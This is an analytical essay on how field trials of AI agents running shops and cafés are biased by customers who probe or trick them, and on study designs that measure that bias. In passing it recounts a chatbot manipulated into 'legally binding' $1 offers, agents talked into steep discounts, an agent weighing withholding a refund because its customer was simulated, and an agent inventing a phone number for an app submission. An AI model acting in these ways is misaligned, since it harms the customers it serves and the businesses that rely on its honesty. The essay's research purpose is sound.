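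American participants who had exploited a cooperative AI also felt little guilt, rating it 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan. The Japanese study found no significant difference in how people treated humans and AIs, and in the Trust game the gap was clearly smaller than in the United States. There may still be a gap in Japan, since the estimate for second players is imprecise enough to allow for a sizeable difference, and 56 percent is lower than 66 percent. Either way, results from a shop in San Francisco may not carry over to one in Tokyo.

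All these participants knew they were in a study, so the games can't fully answer the objection that staged experiments produce the exploitation they find. Comparing how people treat human and AI partners under the same conditions removes any effect of being studied that is equal for both. But telling people that their partner was an AI may have led some to guess what the researchers hoped to find, and the comparison doesn't remove that effect. The description of the AI also didn't mention an owner who would lose money, whereas a shop has one. Karpus and colleagues collected the Japanese data in summer 2021 and the American data earlier, before ChatGPT existed. People who talk to a chatbot every day may feel differently about cheating an AI.

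### Lying to machines

Research on honesty has found a similar pattern. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022) describes two experiments with 848 people. Participants flipped a coin and were paid according to the results they reported. Some reported to a person and others to an automated system. Nobody could check the flips, so the researchers inferred the amount of cheating from how far the reports exceeded what chance would produce.

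The working-paper version says people cheated about three times more with a machine than with a person. An article from the University of Michigan School of Information, where Cohn works, gives cheating rates of 9 percent with a person and 22 percent with a machine, about 2.4 times as high. The two figures probably use different measures. The article also reports that claims of nine or ten successful flips were more than three times as common with a machine. An honest person flipping a fair coin ten times gets nine or ten successes about 1 percent of the time.

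*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises research in which a humanlike machine didn't make people more honest. Other experiments found that people cheated less in front of a robot or an avatar that signalled awareness of the situation than when they were alone. In the paper's own study, a person or a machine might check participants' reports and punish lies. Participants cheated about equally with both when the rules for checking were clear, but more with the machine when the rules were vague. So a business may be able to prevent some cheating by telling customers exactly what it will verify.

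These lies are much smaller than what Anthropic's employees tried. Suppose a shop gives a 25 percent discount on a $20 purchase to anyone who claims to be a student, and that customers lie as often as Cohn's participants. With a human cashier, 9 percent of non-students would falsely claim the discount, costing the shop an average of 45 cents per non-student. With an AI, 22 percent would, costing it $1.10. The shop would lose money steadily without anyone trying to break the agent, and none of the false claims would be worth posting online. Real customers might lie less, because they may fear embarrassment at the till, or more, because they have never signed up for a study.

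Dishonest people in the coin experiments also preferred to report to a machine. If a company offers both human and AI service, the AI may therefore attract a larger share of dishonest customers, even when everyone is there on ordinary business. In the job interviews, applicants who chose the AI had lower language and analytical scores than those who chose a human. Low scores don't imply dishonesty, and these applicants may just have wanted to avoid a person's judgement. In both cases the people who picked the machine differed from the rest, so a company can't assume that customers who choose its AI are typical.

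### Borrowers and their promises

Debt collection can show how people treat an AI outside the laboratory when they have a strong reason to mislead the caller. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that uses both human and AI callers. Each month the lender randomly selected a tenth of its newly overdue debts with more than 300 yuan (about $42) still owed. Through the fifth day after the missed payment, the AI called half of the borrowers and humans called the other half. From the sixth day, humans called everyone.

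By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers had. The gap fell to 0.8 points by day 30 and then barely narrowed over the next 11 months. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI than to a human, and 18 points less likely to pay that day. Those who did promise were less likely to keep their word if they had promised an AI.

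Borrowers were probably not mainly trying to put the AI off, although their broken promises look like the dishonesty in the coin experiments. A promise did stop the lender's automatic calls until the deadline had passed, but borrowers who mainly wanted that should have made more promises to the AI than to humans, and they made far fewer. Choi and colleagues think that borrowers may feel less obliged to a machine, but the AI was also a weaker caller. Its conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average, and the lender was still improving its speech recognition in 2021. Some borrowers may have ignored it for the same reasons they would have ignored an inexperienced human.

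Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds. They usually resisted it by talking briefly and not paying, which costs the lender money but doesn't require tricking the AI.

### One prank among two million orders

By August 2025, the American fast-food chain Taco Bell had an AI taking spoken orders at more than 500 drive-throughs. It had taken about two million orders, according to reports at the time. A video of a customer who apparently crashed the system by ordering 18,000 cups of water spread widely online. Stories about AI in ordinary businesses often make it seem as if customers are constantly trying to break it.

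If the water order had been the only prank, the rate would have been one in two million. There were certainly others, since most people don't film their pranks and most videos don't spread. With 200 pranks the rate would be 0.01 percent, and with 20,000 it would be 1 percent. Either number could have produced a handful of popular videos. But 20,000 pranks would mean about 40 at each restaurant, which the staff would surely have noticed, so asking them would have been more informative than counting videos.

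In another popular video, the AI repeatedly asked a customer what he wanted to drink after he had ordered a large Mountain Dew. He appears to have been an ordinary customer. Videos of this kind mix failures caused by people testing the AI with failures that would happen anyway, and viewers remember both as proof that the AI didn't work. Taco Bell's technology chief told the Wall Street Journal that the company was reconsidering where to use the AI, and that human staff might do better at busy restaurants with long queues. That problem comes from ordinary demand and would remain if the pranks stopped.

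In the best-known older case, from December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told the dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. The dealer didn't sell him the car. The exchange showed that this chatbot followed instructions from strangers. There is no usable count of the customers who used it, so the case can't show what share of them tried to give it instructions.

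The publicity also changed who used the chatbot, because other people came to the site to play with it. An average over the following weekend would have described an audience the story had attracted. To estimate how often ordinary car buyers attack a chatbot, the dealer would have had to count conversations from before the story spread, including routine ones about tyres and opening hours.

### How many, and how persistent?

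Ordinary customers differ from probers most clearly in what they want. They may lie to an AI, keep money they aren't owed or break a promise to it, but they do so for the money or to save themselves trouble. They also refuse to deal with it, which probers hardly ever do. A trial with Anthropic's employees or the Journal's reporters therefore makes elaborate deception look more common than it is, and may miss the customers who leave as soon as they learn that an AI is in charge.

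The number of ordinary customers who probe is much harder to establish. The closest thing to a count comes from the job interviews, where Jabarian and Henkel had a language model sort the transcripts into ten types, including complete interviews, technical failures and refusals to talk to an AI. None of the types covers pranks or attacks, but only 1 percent of the AI's interviews were classed as "others", so interviews that were obviously just pranks were probably rare. The share of applicants who probed could still be higher than 1 percent, because the model could have classed an applicant who gave silly answers as disengaged, and one who tried a trick halfway through an otherwise normal interview as complete.

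Even a reliable count of pranks among job applicants would be a poor guide to how snack buyers behave, because an applicant who jokes with the interviewer may lose the job and a customer who jokes with a vending machine risks nothing. No one appears to have published the share of adversarial or abusive conversations for an AI that serves retail customers. Companies could calculate it from their recordings, but they have little reason to publish how often people insult or trick their systems. The 1 percent of probers in the invented shop's ordinary crowd was only an example, and the true share could be ten times higher or lower. That share would also exclude thieves, whose number depends on how much the agent can give away.

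Persistence is easier to judge, at least indirectly. Choi and colleagues report that customers in the loan study decided within about a minute. A full job interview took 10 to 20 minutes. The reporter who persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine spent hours doing so. Claudius mostly gave in to long stories, so an ordinary customer who makes one false claim and then gives up would rarely expose the weaknesses the reporters found.

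That might change if customers discovered that persistence worked. Eight percent of the job applicants applied more than once, because each application gave them another chance of a job. Someone who learned that an AI shopkeeper usually gave way on the tenth request would have a similar reason to keep asking, and would probably tell friends. Customers in the companies' experiments had little or no such opportunity. No one has measured how ordinary customers behave once they know that they can talk an AI into a lower price.

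## Study designs that measure or reduce the bias

Researchers could measure much of what the published trials leave unknown, including how people's behaviour changes once they hear that a shop is an experiment. Most of the methods come from economics, and few agent studies have used any of them.

### Varying what people are told

Suppose a company has the same agent run many similar vending machines and varies only the signs. Some machines have no sign, some have a sign saying that an AI sets the prices, and the rest have a sign saying both that and that the machine is part of an experiment. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of knowing about the AI, and comparing the last two shows the added effect of knowing about the experiment. The studies of loan customers and truck drivers measured the effect of disclosing an AI, but no agent study appears to have measured the effect of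 disclosing the experiment.

*Field experiments* (Harrison and List, 2004) names six factors that determine how close an experiment is to real life: the people, the information they bring, the goods, the rules, the stakes and the surroundings. It also introduces four classes of experiment, which *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) restates. A laboratory experiment puts a convenience sample, often students, in a setting the researcher constructed. An artefactual field experiment keeps the constructed setting but recruits people from the relevant market, such as professional bidders for a study of auctions. A framed field experiment recruits the same kind of people but uses a natural setting and real stakes, and participants know about the study. A natural field experiment has the same features, except that participants don't know about the study.

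The machines without a sign and those whose sign mentions only the AI would be natural field experiments, and those whose sign mentions the experiment would be framed field experiments. Anthropic's office shop doesn't quite fit any of the four classes. It sold real goods for real money to people who knew about the test, but those people were a convenience sample.

List splits the gap between a laboratory result and the result of a natural field experiment into four parts:

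laboratory result − natural result = Δ_S + Δ_E + Δ_A + Δ_P

Here Δ_S comes from studying the wrong population, Δ_E from the artificial environment, Δ_A from people's awareness of the study, and Δ_P from only some of those invited taking part. A framed field experiment still has Δ_A and Δ_P, which correspond roughly to the behaviour effect and the composition effect. However, List's terms describe errors in the measured effect of a treatment, not in an average such as profit per conversation.

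Where people learn about the experiment determines whether a study measures observer effects alone or also the effect of unrepresentative participants. If customers read a sign about the experiment only after deciding to buy something, it can change what they do but not who came. If the company advertises the experiment in the street, the result includes both effects. A company that tried both could estimate the effect of unrepresentative participants from the difference in results.

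In List's model, people take part if the expected benefit plus any payment, minus the cost of taking part, is worth at least as much to them as their best alternative. People who expect to enjoy probing the agent will come without payment. A free lunch voucher would also attract people who don't care about AI, which should make the participants more typical. According to List, payment removes this selection entirely only if it persuades everyone to take part.

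List also assumes that people who know about a study give more weight to morality and to how they look to others, which usually suggests they will behave more kindly. But in an office where colleagues admire a clever trick, concern for one's image could make people harsher towards the agent. Awareness may therefore make people kinder in one shop and harsher in another, even if both shops put up the same sign about the study.

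The main difficulty is the number of machines required. If conversations were independent, about 280 in each group would give a study an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 5 percent share of probers from a 1 percent share. But customers of the same machine talk to one another, so the company would have to assign signs to whole machines and use several machines for each sign. With only three machines and three signs, it could not separate the effect of a sign from the habits of one office.

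### Telling people what the researchers hope for

Researchers can also test how far participants act to please them by openly telling participants what they want. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, told some participants that they were expected to do more of something than they normally would, and others that they were expected to do less. If these statements are stronger than any hints already in the study, participants' natural behaviour should lie between the two groups' averages.

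The researchers applied this method to eleven standard tasks in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants. A mild statement of what they expected moved the two groups an average of 0.13 standard deviations apart, and in most tasks the difference was not statistically significant. A stronger version, which told people that they would "do us a favor" by doing more or less, moved the groups an average of 0.6 standard deviations apart, with differences from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. Under the mild wording, when people divided money with a stranger, those asked for less generosity gave 17 percent less than those asked for more. Under the strong wording, they gave 42 percent less.

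De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed the later evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and concluded that these effects have limited potential impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. This is reassuring for ordinary economics experiments, but people using an AI shop may get much stronger hints about what its developers want to see.

The method's mathematical model shows why this matters. Apply it to a shop, and let a customer's belief about the researchers' wishes run from −1 (certain that they want people to break the agent) to 1 (certain that they want normal shopping). Let p_L be how informative the customer considers the hints that breaking is the point, and p_T how informative they consider an explicit request to shop normally, both on a scale from 0 to 1. After getting both signals, the customer's belief is

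(p_T − p_L) / (1 − p_T × p_L)

With p_T at 0.6 and p_L at 0.4, the belief is about 0.26, so the request outweighs the hints. With p_L at 0.8, the belief is about −0.38, so the customer still thinks the researchers would rather see the agent fail, as does everyone else who got the same request. Both groups then probe more than they naturally would, so natural behaviour lies outside the range the study reports.

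The method also assumes that people want to comply. De Quidt and colleagues call participants who do the opposite "defiers" and show that the method still works with some defiers but fails with too many. They found strong evidence that their participants complied, but most were online workers who had to maintain a high approval rating. Probers may be different, because someone who enjoys outwitting a machine might take a request to behave normally as a challenge. One remedy is to make opposite requests of the same person at different times, identify the defiers and swap their results before calculating the range.

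People may also respond less to researchers' wishes when money is at stake. In a task that measured effort, strong requests changed unpaid participants' effort about 3.5 times as much as paid participants' effort. Chatting with an AI shopkeeper in an office is free, so the developers' wishes may influence people's jokes more than their purchases.

The method needs two groups for one agent and four to compare two agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old agent grants 12 discounts per 100 customers when the developers ask people to push it and 8 when they ask people to go easy. A new agent grants 5 and 3. The new agent's reduction in discounts per 100 customers is then between 3 (8 minus 5) and 9 (12 minus 3). Since this range excludes zero, the new agent is better whatever customers thought the developers wanted, if the method's assumptions hold.

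No agent field experiment appears to have given two groups of participants opposite requests. *Agents of Chaos* encouraged volunteers to break its agents, which resembles one half of this design, but it had no group with the opposite request.

### Ordinary customers and attackers in separate groups

A trial that mixes ordinary customers with probers measures neither group well. If 1 percent of an ordinary crowd are probers, a company needs about 10,000 conversations to observe 100 of them. It could instead recruit 100 probers for one copy of the shop and let ordinary customers use another. This design gives the average outcome for each group and stops a successful prober from lowering the prices that ordinary customers pay. However, it can't show how common probers are in ordinary use.

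Keeping both groups matters because an agent can improve with one while getting worse with the other. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk about Andon Labs' tests, Petersson (2026) said that when Gemini ran the Stockholm café, a customer asked for a 99 percent discount and got it. Its replacement, GPT-5.5, was much harder to manipulate, but it also refused a free item to an influencer who offered to advertise the café to a claimed 17,000 followers. Petersson thought this offer looked worthwhile, although nobody knows whether it would have brought in customers.

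Recruited attackers may be more skilled and patient than those who turn up without being asked. Researchers can partly correct for this by reporting the share of attackers who have succeeded after one message, three messages, ten and so on. A shop whose customers rarely send more than three messages could then use the figure for three. These figures would have been especially informative about Claudius, which usually resisted short tricks but was fooled by long stories.

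Comparing recruited attackers with ordinary customers requires a second shop and fees for the attackers. No agent study appears to have run both groups. Gray Swan's contests recruited attackers, and Anthropic's office and newsroom trials had no comparison group of ordinary customers.

### Labelling conversations by intent

A company that has already run a mixed trial can sort the conversations afterwards. Two coders independently read what each customer wrote and label the customer as ordinary, a prober, a helper, a curious visitor or unclear. The coders must not see how the conversation ended. If they know that the agent gave away a games console, they will be inclined to call the customer a prober, and the labels will then exaggerate the difference between the groups.

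The company can then report the average outcome for each type and recalculate the total for a more typical mix of participants. In the invented shop from earlier, the profit per conversation is 2 − 12d dollars, where d is the share of probers. The table also assumes that each prober makes one attempt and that the agent gives in to one attempt in five.

| Share of probers (d) | Profit per conversation | Successful attempts per 10,000 conversations |
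|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.99 | 2 |
| 1% | $1.88 | 20 |
| 5% | $1.40 | 100 |
| 30% (in the experiment) | −$1.60 | 600 |

Nobody knows the true share of probers among ordinary customers, but a rough guess may be good enough to forecast profit. If the share is between 0.1 and 5 percent, the shop earns between $1.40 and $1.99 per conversation, although the experiment itself lost money. The number of successful attempts to trick the agent varies fiftyfold over the same range, so a rough guess may be useless for forecasting it.

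Reweighting corrects only for the mix of people, not for changes in their behaviour, and even that correction can fail if coders misread people's intent. Suppose the trial has 100 conversations, 30 with probers, and the coders mistake three of the probers for ordinary customers. The 73 conversations labelled ordinary then earn an average of $1.51 instead of $2. At a 1 percent share of probers, the forecast falls from $1.88 to $1.39, about as much as if the true share had risen to 5 percent. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the coders label seven of the 70 ordinary customers as probers, the forecast is $1.90, because the group containing the mislabelled customers has a weight of only 1 percent. Coders should therefore worry more about missing probers than about mislabelling ordinary customers, as long as the customers they wrongly exclude aren't unusual in some other way.

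Some conversations are hard to label. The influencer at the café may have wanted to get a free coffee, test the agent or have an honest exchange. Researchers can calculate the result twice, once counting all the unclear conversations as ordinary and once counting them all as probing, and report both results.

Reweighting also fails when one type of participant affects another, as when a prober talks the agent into lowering prices for everybody. Restoring the prices after each conversation would prevent this, but it would hide damage that a real shop would suffer. It may be better to treat a whole day as the unit and compare days on which a prober succeeded with days on which none did. This takes far more data, because a month of trading supplies hundreds of conversations but only about 30 days.

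Weighting also cannot make up for a type of participant who never appeared. When Andon Labs asked GPT to justify the opening hours of Petersson's café, it analysed past sales and concluded that the current hours were best because it had no sales outside them. The café had never been open at any other time. An office trial with no thieves likewise provides no data on theft. Suppose that thieves would make up 2 percent of conversations in a public shop, and that each could bring in anything from a $2 profit to a $100 loss. If the forecast for everyone else is an average profit of $1.88 per conversation, the overall forecast ranges from a profit of $1.88 to a loss of about 16 cents. This wide range includes the uncertainty about theft that the single figure of $1.88 leaves out.

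Labeling the chat logs costs little compared with running a shop, since it needs only the logs and some patient readers. No agent field experiment in a shop or an office appears to have published such labels. The AI Village's transcripts would be a good place to start, because they include the months when viewers could write in the chat. Binksmith's suggested research questions for the transcripts are mostly about the agents, such as which ones exaggerate their success most often. Researchers could also count how many viewers helped, distracted or tricked the agents, and track how those numbers changed.

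### Waiting for the novelty to fade

If probing comes mainly from novelty, a company can wait and plot its results against the time since opening. Suppose that the invented shop starts with 30 percent probers and that the excess over an ordinary 1 percent halves every month. After m months, the share of probers is

1% + 29% × (1/2)^m

With the same number of conversations each day, the shop loses an average of about $0.63 per conversation in the first month and earns about $1.80 in the sixth, although the agent hasn't changed. A one-month trial would make the business look like it was failing. The plot would show the profit levelling off, and the level it reaches is a better estimate for an established shop than the average of the whole period.

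Waiting for the novelty to fade works only if the developers leave the agent unchanged, which few of them want to do for six months. The model may also be out of date by then. Profit before fixed costs at the Stockholm café seemed to improve after GPT-5.5 took over from Gemini, but Gemini had been running the café when newspapers were covering its opening. Petersson said the conditions were too messy for a clear comparison.

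Andon Labs could have learned more by waiting until the launch publicity had faded and then alternating the two models every week or two, so that both served the same neighbourhood at about the same stage of the café's operation. Each model would still have inherited the other's stock and mistakes, so the analysis should exclude the first days after each switch.

Opening several shops at different times is another way to separate the effect of novelty from other changes over time. If a new shop and a six-month-old one run on the same model in the same week, differences in the model or the season can't explain a gap in their results, though differences in location can. Researchers should also plot first-time and returning customers separately. Anthropic's profit chart and the café's public balance both show results over time, but neither isolates the effect of novelty because the agents changed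 over the same period.

### Simulated customers

Developers can avoid recruiting people by having language models play the customers. Simulated customers are cheap, and the developer can set the share of probers to exactly 1 percent, simulate a year of trading many times, and then repeat the runs at 5 percent. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace goes further than Andon Labs' Vending-Bench by having language models act for both the customers and the businesses.

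These studies show how an agent does with the crowd its developers specified, but not whether real customers resemble that crowd. Microsoft's researchers found that their simulated customers strongly favoured the first offer they received. A business agent could therefore do well in the simulation by answering quickly, whereas a person looking for a restaurant might compare several.

Direct comparisons suggest that simulated users can be poor substitutes for people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with human participants in retail customer service, and reports that the simulated users may be unreliable and can show demographic biases. An agent tuned on them could then serve some groups of real customers badly. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) checked whether AI agents reproduce the findings of published experiments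 on people. The agents sometimes missed an effect or reversed it, and sometimes got its direction right but its size wrong. Matching the real share of probers therefore doesn't help much if the simulated probers give up earlier or later than real ones would.

The agent under test may also notice that its customers aren't real. In one simulation, Anthropic's model Fable considered withholding a refund for a defective item, reasoning that the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt. A low rate of refunds in such a simulation would be weak evidence of how the agent treats real people. The problem was reversed in Anthropic's office, where the customers treated the shop as a game.

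Andon Labs has tried to combine real and simulated trials by copying an agent from a running business, with its whole history, and continuing from that point in simulation. Petersson says this greatly reduces the agent's suspicion, especially in the first few turns, though he gave no figures. In a demonstration, he asked a copy of the San Francisco shop's agent whether it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running a very real store. This is weak evidence, since a suspicious agent could have given the same answer.

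A listener had asked one of Andon Labs' AI-run radio stations for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini had played it. The company used the method to replay the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. This doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never would, because even a model that plays the song 11 percent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of not playing it in 25 replays.

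Replaying a real request removes one source of bias completely, because every model receives the same words from the same person. It shows the outcome for that request, but not how often listeners make such requests. The replay also becomes less realistic with every turn, because a simulated customer has to answer whatever the new model says. The method therefore suits a single decision better than a negotiation over 140 messages.

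Petersson once considered Vending-Bench a more realistic test than vending machines in AI laboratories. In the 2026 talk, Petersson said that imitating real customers was pretty much impossible and that future tests should start from real deployments. The two views are compatible because AI laboratory staff and language models are both poor substitutes for the public.

### What researchers may hide

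The most informative designs conceal something, which researchers must justify. In the United States, the main ethical guideline is the Belmont Report of 1979. As List explains, it allows researchers to withhold information if the study requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a suitable plan for telling people afterwards. The Common Rule, which puts these principles into regulation, lets an ethics board waive informed consent on similar conditions, including that the waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare. The rule mainly covers federally funded research, so a private company that tests an AI shopkeeper may not need a board's approval.

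List defends natural field experiments partly by pointing out that companies and governments constantly try new prices and policies on people without asking them or measuring the results. An experiment exposes people to much the same thing and at least produces evidence. This is a good argument for not telling customers about an experiment on a business practice they would encounter anyway. It is weaker when researchers introduce the agent themselves, because nobody would have dealt with it without the study.

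In a covert experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, undisclosed AI accounts joined live debates with users. The experiment ended after moderators, users and Reddit's administrators objected. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the published comments, argues that rules based on individual consent can miss harm to a community. It suggests that future guidelines may need to require community consultation and disclosure of AI authorship, and to ban impersonation. Users also asked how the researchers could know that the accounts replying to the AI accounts belonged to people. Many participants in a hidden online experiment may be other bots, which would make the sample less representative of human users.

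European Union law now rules out most studies that conceal the AI. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people who deal directly with an AI system learn that it is one by the first interaction at the latest, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Researchers therefore can't wait until the end of a sales call to tell them. The Act exempts some research and testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

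Article 50 doesn't require anyone to announce an experiment, so a European company can still compare customers who know only about the AI with customers who also know about the study, subject to the usual rules on consent and personal data. It could probably also let an agent manage a café without telling customers who order from a human barista, since they never deal with the AI directly. It would have to tell suppliers and job applicants who talk to the agent that they are dealing with an AI.

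If researchers tell each shop customer about the study after a purchase, the first to hear may tell the rest of the office while the trial is still running. Researchers can instead inform everyone at once after the trial closes, but they will not be able to find passers-by who paid in cash.

Asking for general consent in advance is a reasonable compromise. People could agree that some shop they use in the coming year may be part of a study, without learning which shop or why. By the time they buy a drink from the machine, most will have stopped thinking about the study. This should reduce the behaviour effect, but it leaves part of the composition effect, because people who sign up for studies differ from those who don't.

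### Recommendations for open-world evaluations

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose common standards for trials in which agents attempt long, messy tasks in the real world. They recommend that evaluators state what they are measuring, record every human intervention, publish the agent's logs, monitor it in real time, do practice runs first and report the cost. None of the six recommendations is to describe the people the agent dealt with, and none covers their consent.

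Published logs would let outsiders label conversations by intent. Real-time monitoring could stop an agent from bothering strangers, and Kapoor and colleagues mention the AI Village's unsolicited emails as a reason for it. A record of interventions would show some of the help that makes agents look more capable than they are.

A record of human help is incomplete if it covers only the organisers. Kapoor and colleagues' survey of earlier trials lists the human role in the AI Village as "setup-only", which leaves out the help that viewers gave through the chat.

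Kapoor and colleagues ran their first trial under unusually realistic conditions. They told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, where Apple's reviewers handled it as part of their normal work. The app was on sale after about ten days, although the agent had given Apple an invented phone number. The researchers stopped their practice runs before submission to avoid burdening the reviewers, and told Apple's security team about the results four weeks before publishing them.

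Kapoor and colleagues told the agent about the evaluation. They reasoned that capable models may work it out anyway, and that an agent which completes a task has shown that it can, whether or not it believed it was being evaluated. This argument holds for publishing an app but is less convincing for how an agent treats people. They acknowledge that their instructions, which counted avoidable requests for help against the agent, may have encouraged it to make up the phone number instead of asking for it.

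A seventh recommendation could be that evaluators report how they recruited the counterparties, what those people knew about the AI and the experiment, what they could gain or lose, and how many conversations and attempted tricks there were. Anthropic and Andon Labs could have published most of this for their shops with little effort, since the conversations were in writing.
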